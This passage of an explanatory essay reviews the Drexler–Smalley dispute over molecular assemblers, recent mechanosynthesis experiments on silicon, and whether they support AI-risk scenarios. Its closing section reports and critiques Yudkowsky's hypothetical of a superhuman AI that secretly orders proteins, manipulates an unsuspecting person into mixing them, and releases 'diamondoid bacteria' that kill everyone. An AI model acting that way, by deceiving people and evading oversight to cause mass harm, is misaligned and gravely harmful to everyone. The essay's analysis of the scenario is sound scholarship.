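Catalysis in general does not need a liquid either. Factories have used solid iron to make ammonia from hot gases for over a century, and Ho and Lee used a microscope to join their reactants in a vacuum at very low temperature. Drexler wrote in a June 2004 letter to the magazine that he had yet to find a scientist willing to endorse the argument about water. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reproduces the letter.

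Smalley's demand for an enzyme-like tool is more reasonable, and Drexler came close to accepting it. In his second letter, Drexler allowed for "bound groups" beside the reactive ones, which would serve some of the functions of a solvent or catalyst. Smalley wanted a fairly large group of atoms around the site to activate the reactants and guide them together. Both descriptions fit a tool with a carefully shaped tip, but they still disagreed about whether such a tip could work dry, and for how many reactions.

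### The "very, very short list"

Drexler answered the dilemma by describing the nanofactory, which has conveyors and computers but no enzymes or roaming nanobots. He called reactions under positional control "machine-phase" chemistry. He argued that machinery can prevent most side reactions by keeping apart molecules that shouldn't meet. If two molecules that do meet would give the wrong product, the designer can change their positions, the reactants or the groups around them, or choose another product. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and a vast range of organic compounds. Drexler concluded that factories with positional control could combine such materials in complex and precise structures.

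The conclusion needs more support than this. A chemist can often tolerate a reaction that goes wrong a tenth of the time by discarding the waste, but an atom bonded in the wrong place inside a gear is much harder to remove. Vapour deposition grows diamond through enormous numbers of random collisions, so its success is weak evidence that one tool can put one carbon atom where a designer wants it.

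Smalley replied that an arm controls only a few directions of motion, while a reaction follows a path through a "many-dimensional hyperspace", with dimensions for the motions of all the atoms involved. If that made controlled reactions impossible, ordinary chemistry wouldn't work either. A chemist stirring a flask doesn't steer any of those motions individually, yet many reactions still give the intended product because molecules mostly take the route with the lowest energy barrier. The arm has to bring the molecules to a place where the intended reaction is much easier than any other.

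Transition-state theory, which Drexler cited, gives an idea of how much easier. The rate at which molecules cross a barrier of height *E* is proportional to e<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup>. If the barrier to a wrong reaction is higher than the barrier to the right one by Δ*E*, and the two routes are otherwise alike, then

error rate ≈ e<sup>−Δ*E*/*kT*</sup>

At 300 kelvin, the minimal assembler's error rate of one in 10<sup>8</sup> requires an energy gap of about 46 kilojoules per mole, and a rate of one in 10<sup>15</sup> requires about 86. Breaking an ordinary carbon–carbon bond takes around 350, so gaps of this size are not outlandish. But the designer needs such a gap between the intended reaction and every possible wrong one at every step, and only calculation or experiment on the particular tool and surface can show whether it exists.

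Smalley wrote that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "a very, very short list". Drexler gave no such list in his letters. He referred readers to *Nanosystems*, and the only specific reaction in the feature is the one in the caption about depositing carbon. Merkle and a colleague, Walch, had published quantum calculations for a version of that reaction in 1998, and Merkle complained through the Foresight Institute that Smalley ignored this literature and "veers off into metaphors about boys and girls in love". The complaint is fair, since Smalley never picked a proposed reaction and showed how it would fail, but only a handful of reactions had been calculated, so the list was still short.

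A short list of reactions might be enough, though. The ribosome makes every protein in the body by repeating essentially one bond-forming reaction with different amino acids. A nanofactory needs reactions that can build useful parts and replacement tools, however few those reactions are. The 65 sequences that Freitas and Merkle published in 2008 are the most direct attempt to supply them. Drexler left Smalley's best objection largely unanswered in 2003.

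### Who has to prove what

Freitas and Merkle observe in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that one workable design would prove an assembler feasible, while a proof of impossibility has to cover every design, including those nobody has thought of. By saying "never", Smalley made the claim that is harder to prove, and he didn't come close to proving it. In his last letter he even treated Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him, although a person can be right that something is possible without knowing how to build it.

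Drexler also had to support his own claims, which went well beyond saying that the question was open. He wrote that suitable reactions would be as reliable as digital switching in a computer, and that the analysis behind this had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny". But Foresight was complaining at the time that sceptics typically ignored the research literature, and if they did, the fact that the analysis survived is weak evidence that it was right. Freitas and Merkle compare the lack of assemblers to the lack of moon rockets in 1950, but engineers had already sent smaller rockets into space by then, and nobody had built even a simple assembler.

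In both of his published letters, Drexler also asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. To justify a review, he needed to show only that the question was important and unsettled. Smalley didn't respond to the request.

### "You and people around you have scared our children"

Smalley could have defended calling molecular manufacturing "extremely difficult" far more easily than calling it "impossible", but the weaker claim would not have reassured anyone worried about its dangers. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had brought the dangers of self-replicating machines to a wide audience with his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* added to the alarm. According to Baum, Smalley believed that such speculation threatened public support for nanotechnology. In his 2000 essay he had urged that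 a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not stop the national research programme.

Smalley's closing letter ends by describing a talk he had given to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston. They had written essays beforehand, and nearly half of the 30 he read assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. Most of the writers were deeply worried. He told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children" and that no such monster would ever exist.

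Drexler argued instead that because others could abuse the technology, the United States and its allies should study it vigorously, and that failing to develop it would amount to unilateral disarmament. He also warned that false reassurance would bring a backlash against scientists. His case depended on molecular manufacturing being feasible, while Smalley's reassurance depended on it being impossible, so both men had a reason to sound more certain than their chemical arguments justified.

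The fear also kept the argument focused on the wrong machine. Smalley's last paragraph attacks the "self-replicating mechanical nanobot", although Drexler had just said that his factories contained none. Drexler's allies added to the confusion. *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2003), appeared on the same day as the exchange. It defended Drexler but insisted that trillions of nanobots would be affordable only if they replicated themselves, and Kurzweil agreed that self-replication was gravely dangerous.

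Congress was drafting the 2003 nanotechnology act at the same time. An early version called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final version replaced this with "molecular self-assembly", a much more limited field. Phoenix protested on the website Nanotechnology Now that the names were similar enough to fool people.

### How readers and scholars judged the exchange

The journalist Howard Lovy, in *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003), thought the quarrel was partly about pride, reputation and "a place in the pantheon". In January 2004 the magazine printed eight letters from readers, who mostly discussed the science. Merkle, in Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*, counted five in favour of molecular manufacturing, one clearly against and two that seemed sceptical. This count is weak evidence of readers' opinion, because Merkle was on Drexler's side, and so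 was Chris Phoenix, who is listed among the letter writers in the published record of *Drexler and Smalley* (Appelman, Phoenix and colleagues, 2004).

One reader wondered whether molecular manufacturing would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Drexler answered in his June letter that the same reasoning would rule out crystals and living things. He was right, because a machine can put atoms in order as long as it gives off enough heat.

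Bueno, a philosopher, thinks the two men talked past each other because they shared no standard for judging an assembler. Drexler wanted a design consistent with physical law, and Smalley wanted effects that a chemist could produce and control in a laboratory. Bueno sees some common ground in their reliance on instruments such as microscopes to control matter at this scale, and for that reason he prefers Smalley's demand for detectable results. His account explains much of their irritation with each other, but it exaggerates the gap between them. Chemists and engineers use the same quantum mechanics, and whether a particular tool leaves a carbon atom in the intended place doesn't depend on which of them is asking. Bueno also says that Drexler demands "perfect control", but Drexler had specified acceptable error rates.

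In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin (2011) put more of the responsibility on the magazine. They class *Chemical & Engineering News* as "para-scientific" media, publications closely tied to scientific journals that also address other audiences. They argue that such media actively recruited Drexler and Smalley and turned a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed views, which then influenced policy and research agendas. The feature's format supports their account. Its subject was whether assemblers were physically possible, and it gave the space to one man who said yes and another who said no. It left no room for a sceptic like Jones, who accepted that nanoscale machines were possible but doubted that assemblers would work.

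## What has been tested since 2003, and does it support scenarios of AI-built diamondoid machines?

In 2006 Drexler got something close to the independent review he had asked for. The 2003 nanotechnology act mentioned only molecular self-assembly, but the National Research Council's committee also considered molecular manufacturing. Its assessment takes up a few pages of *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the whole federal nanotechnology programme.

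### A sceptical review that asked for experiments

The committee wrote that Drexler's technical arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge", but found them hard to evaluate because many of the underlying ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. It pointed out that a model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which engineers later built, and to current studies of space elevators, which nobody has built yet.

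The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could perform, how many errors they would make, or how fast and efficiently they would run. It recommended funding researchers who could "produce experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models".

Drexler took this as good news. In a January 2010 blog post, reprinted in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2010), he admitted that the tone was sceptical but called the substance "a sharp rebuke to the conventional wisdom". In *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014*, Beckstead (2014) reports that Drexler went further, saying that the committee had found no fundamental problems with his analysis and that its recommendation to fund research had disappeared from the executive summary.

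Drexler was right that the committee identified no error in *Nanosystems*. But it didn't report a detailed check of his calculations, and it found his theory hard to evaluate, which is far from endorsing it. His complaint about the summary is half right. In the summary, the National Research Council leaves out the sentence about funding but still calls experiments "appropriate" for finding out what molecular manufacturing could do.

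A technology roadmap followed in 2007, with Drexler as its lead technical consultant. He told Beckstead that it had little visible effect, perhaps because it lacked influential participants and its recommendations were too diffuse.

### Single atoms and a difficult diamond

A few experiments of the kind the committee wanted already existed. In 2003, months before the debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used mechanical force alone to pull one chosen atom out of a silicon surface and fill the hole with another, by gently pressing a microscope tip into the surface. Moriarty recounts in GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014) that other researchers later swapped a tin atom on a tip for a silicon atom in a surface.

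These experiments were on silicon, but Drexler's factory would build with diamond. At a public discussion quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Moriarty complained that nobody had taken even the most basic step of pulling a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. He then set out to do the experiments himself, and a British research council gave him £1.53 million over five years to test the proposals of Freitas and Merkle, according to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally*.

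The diamond work, which began in 2008, failed at an early stage. Moriarty later explained that ten months of effort produced only a few blurry images of the surface. A silicon surface is easy to prepare, since passing a current through the sample heats it to about 1,200 °C and leaves large flat terraces. A damaged tip is also easy to restore by pushing it into the silicon. Diamond is too hard for that, so each time the tip lost its shape his group had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. After about a year they switched to silicon, where they had much more success, including the *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface (video)* that the Foresight Institute publicized. (A dimer is a bonded pair of atoms.)

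Moriarty's group never got far enough to try the diamond reactions properly, so the project didn't show that they fail. In 2014 he told GiveWell that atomically precise manufacturing was probably feasible in principle for a fairly narrow set of materials, and that silicon looked more promising than diamondoid. He thought, optimistically, that researchers might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, though not in a way that could be scaled up.

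### A microscope turned upside down

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp tip about a nanometre from a surface and applies a voltage, called the bias, between them. Electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling, producing a current that falls roughly tenfold for every 0.1 nanometres the gap widens. This sensitivity lets the microscope trace the outlines of single atoms as the tip moves across the surface. A larger bias can also break bonds, and since the 1990s researchers have used it to remove hydrogen atoms from silicon.

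The tip is the weak point for mechanosynthesis. A reaction depends on the last few atoms of the tip, but experimenters often prepare tips by touching them to a surface, which leaves those atoms in an unknown arrangement.

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, found a way round this. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, it began as Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. Freitas and Merkle are among the many co-authors on its three main papers. The earliest, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025), describes a method that swaps the roles of tip and surface.

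Their moving probe is a silicon chip with a small pyramid on it. Heating the pyramid to 1,200 °C flattens its peak into a clean terrace tens of nanometres across. Molecules scattered on the opposite surface serve as the sharp tips. Each has a cage of adamantane (the small piece of diamond lattice from the dispute with Jones) with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Three legs fix the cage to the surface, and two more carbon atoms stick up from the germanium, capped by an iodine atom.

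Passing the chip over one of these molecules produces an image of the chip's flat top. The experimenters can then use the same molecule as a tool on a site they have just seen. Afterwards they move the chip over a fresh molecule to inspect the result. The experiments take place in a very good vacuum, mostly at about 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero.

### Taking hydrogen off and putting carbon on

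Barrera and colleagues first coated the chip's terrace with hydrogen. They raised the bias to knock the iodine off a molecule, leaving its end carbon with an unpaired electron. They lined the molecule up with a chosen hydrogen atom, set the bias to zero, and brought the chip and the molecule together, going 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) deeper on each attempt until the image changed. The molecule took the hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

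Moving the hydrogen from silicon to carbon releases about 2 electronvolts, but when the surfaces are further apart, the hydrogen must first cross a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts. At 4.4 kelvin, *kT* is only 0.00038 electronvolts, so the factor e<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup> for crossing that barrier by heat is about e<sup>−3,200</sup>, which is effectively zero. In the calculations, the barrier shrinks and then vanishes as the surfaces approach. The mechanical motion therefore makes the reaction possible, which is what Drexler meant by mechanosynthesis.

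Five months later, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported adding material with the same kind of molecule. They used the bias to strip two hydrogen atoms from facing rows of silicon, leaving two reactive sites. With the bias at zero, they brought an uncapped molecule up to the gap between the sites, and its end carbon bonded to one silicon atom. As they pulled back, the two carbons broke away from the germanium, tipped over and also bonded to the second silicon atom.

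This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The team repeated it at nine sites to draw an X with 18 carbon atoms. They also used a new tool to extend carbon already on the surface into a four-carbon chain, which no one had reported before. In another sequence, they made two such chains side by side in four steps. After placing the first unit, they placed a second beside it in 71 of 73 attempts, extended one of the pair in 45 of 49, and extended the other in 27 of 32.

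In a third paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (June 2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues tried the same tool on bare silicon, without a hydrogen coating. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They then shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium with carbon, which grips the two-carbon end more tightly. The new tool never lost its carbon, and it removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. One operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, which the team then removed.

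### What is left of Smalley's objections

These reactions worked without enzymes, liquid, or extra manipulators to hold the neighbouring atoms. In most attempts, the tool released its carbon where the experimenters wanted it. Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections are therefore wrong as general laws.

The comparisons between experiments are more informative than any single yield. The site matters a great deal, since one tool worked as intended 93 per cent of the time on a prepared site but left its carbon 54 per cent of the time on bare silicon. On the same bare silicon, a modified tool produced a single outcome instead of an even mixture. Drexler had said in 2003 that a designer who got the wrong product could change the reactants or the groups around them, and the CBN chemists did that. But their tool also fits Smalley's better argument quite well, since he had said the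 reaction needed a carefully arranged group of atoms around it, though he was wrong that it had to happen in a liquid.

His "very, very short list" is still short, but it has gained a few entries: removing hydrogen from silicon, removing silicon from silicon, adding two carbon atoms to silicon, and adding two carbon atoms to carbon. Chemists make each tool molecule in advance, and it is used up after one transfer, whereas Drexler's factory would have to recharge its tools millions of times.

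The cold also matters, because a tool of a given stiffness wobbles nearly nine times less at 4 kelvin than at room temperature, and about half as much at 77 kelvin, by the formula σ² = *kT*/*k*<sub>s</sub>. Quantum motion, which the formula ignores, makes the real difference smaller. The experiments therefore show that the chemistry can work when the tool is held almost still, but they don't test Drexler's claim that a stiff arm could hold it still enough at room temperature.

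### How far the yields are from a machine

The yields of the four steps that made the pair of chains multiply to about 70 per cent:

0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

That is good for four steps, but errors compound. At 93 per cent per step, a sequence of 100 steps would finish without a fault about once in 1,400 tries. The minimal assembler in *Nanosystems* has about 20 million atoms and an error rate of one in 10<sup>8</sup>. If each atom takes one operation, a copy would come out perfect about 82 per cent of the time. Getting from a 7 per cent error rate to one in 10<sup>8</sup> would mean reducing it by a factor of about seven million.

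Removing silicon succeeded in all 163 attempts, but the true error rate could still be nearly 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating a rate of one in 10<sup>8</sup> by the same method would take about 300 million attempts without a failure.

This arithmetic is too pessimistic because it treats every error as final. The microscope can show a mistake, and another tool can sometimes correct it. But Cowie and colleagues took a new image after every 50-picometre advance, and Drexler's arms, which would have to do a million operations a second, would have no time for that. Some faults also cannot be repaired yet. The last step of the sequence sometimes gave a particular wrong product, and the team proposed two explanations but could not tell which was right.

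Nobody has used these tools to build a diamond lattice, a moving part or anything that copies itself. The chains lie on a silicon surface, so Moriarty's small three-dimensional objects have not been built yet either.

Early commentary came mostly from people who already favoured the approach. A CBN scientist's blog post, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, called the hydrogen result "the first big/very small step". Future Timeline (2026), a popular website, credited the carbon work with avoiding the tweezers that sceptics had attacked, though *Nanosystems* had already done without them in 1992. The most careful assessment is Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, written for people interested in cryonics, who hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies. It fairly concludes that, in these limited systems, Smalley's objections about fingers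 have turned out to describe "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions".

A judgement from outsiders would carry more weight. Everyone who wrote the June paper works or has worked for CBN, which hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has filed patents. The company keeps the underlying data private, though Blue and colleagues invite academics to request it. These ties and the private data are no reason to doubt the results, which rest on hundreds of trials and on images that match simulations, but they make a repetition by another laboratory especially valuable.

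### Diamondoid bacteria

Some writers on AI risk have borrowed Drexler's machines. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that an AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* describes the least he would expect such an AI to be able to do. It emails DNA sequences to companies that will turn them into proteins, and gets some unsuspecting person to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a primitive nanofactory, which leads to "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and elements from the air. They spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and strike everyone at the same time.

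The scenario combines Drexler's 1981 route from proteins to stiff materials with the free-living replicators of *Engines of Creation*, an idea he had given up by 1992. The calculations in *Nanosystems* cover sealed machinery supplied with purified ingredients. Even if they are all correct, they lend little support to a microbe-like diamond machine that gathers its own raw materials from the environment.

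Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares rely less on the idea in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI in its main story does much of its damage with an engineered virus, and they stress that nobody can predict which method a superhuman AI would choose. The book's online supplement defends nanotechnology, largely by citing living cells as proof that molecular machines can copy themselves. Showing that diamondoid bacteria are impossible would therefore not affect most of their case about AI.

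A physicist who writes as titotal examined the diamondoid version in 2023 and thought it had very little support. Researchers had tried and failed to put two carbon atoms on a diamond surface because they couldn't image the surface reliably. In titotal's view, even a very capable AI would need a lot of laboratory research to get further. The 2026 results make part of this critique out of date, since experimenters can now put two carbon atoms on a chosen site and have done so hundreds of times. But those sites are on silicon, and the CBN papers don't address the difficulties with diamond that stopped Moriarty.

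Yudkowsky's scenario requires diamondoid replicators to be possible. The new experiments support one requirement for such replicators, reliable chemistry by mechanical positioning. A replicator in the open air would also have to pull carbon out of carbon dioxide, a very stable molecule, and protect its reactive tools from water and oxygen. The CBN tools arrive with their carbon already attached and capped, and they work in a vacuum. Molecular machinery in plants does take carbon from the air, but uses it to make soft, wet material.

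An AI would also have to be able to design the machines, and the experiments give mixed evidence on how well calculation can guide that design. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strength of the two bonds that compete as the tool pulls away, and got 5.200 electronvolts for the bond to the tool and 5.139 for the bond to the surface. These figures suggest that the carbon should stay on the tool, but it nearly always went to the surface. The difference is smaller than the usual error in such calculations, and the geometry of the pull also matters, so only the experiment could settle it. The June team, however, expected that replacing germanium with carbon would make the tool keep its carbon, because the new bond was clearly stronger, and it did every time. An AI could choose steps with wide margins, as good engineers do, and it might calculate much better than people can now. It is unknown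 whether it could find wide margins for every step of a whole machine.

The scenario's weakest point is speed. Nanofactory Corporation existed by 2008, and its successor reported removing its first hydrogen atoms this way at the end of 2025. A better-funded group, or an AI running many microscopes at once, could surely have done it in less than 17 years. But some steps take time however clever the planner is. The silicon samples, for example, have to bake for several hours before use. Yudkowsky's AI avoids microscopes by starting with proteins, and it might learn far more from each experiment than people do. Proteins can assemble themselves into working machines in a beaker, but no one has yet made any that build diamond, or that build a machine that could. The silicon experiments don't show how many attempts that would take.

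Drexler told Beckstead in 2014 that even rapid progress would be unlikely to surprise people who were watching the field, because they would first see stiffer nanostructures and mechanisms with more moving parts. The one exception he allowed was a secret project, which he considered implausible at the time but which is what Yudkowsky has in mind.
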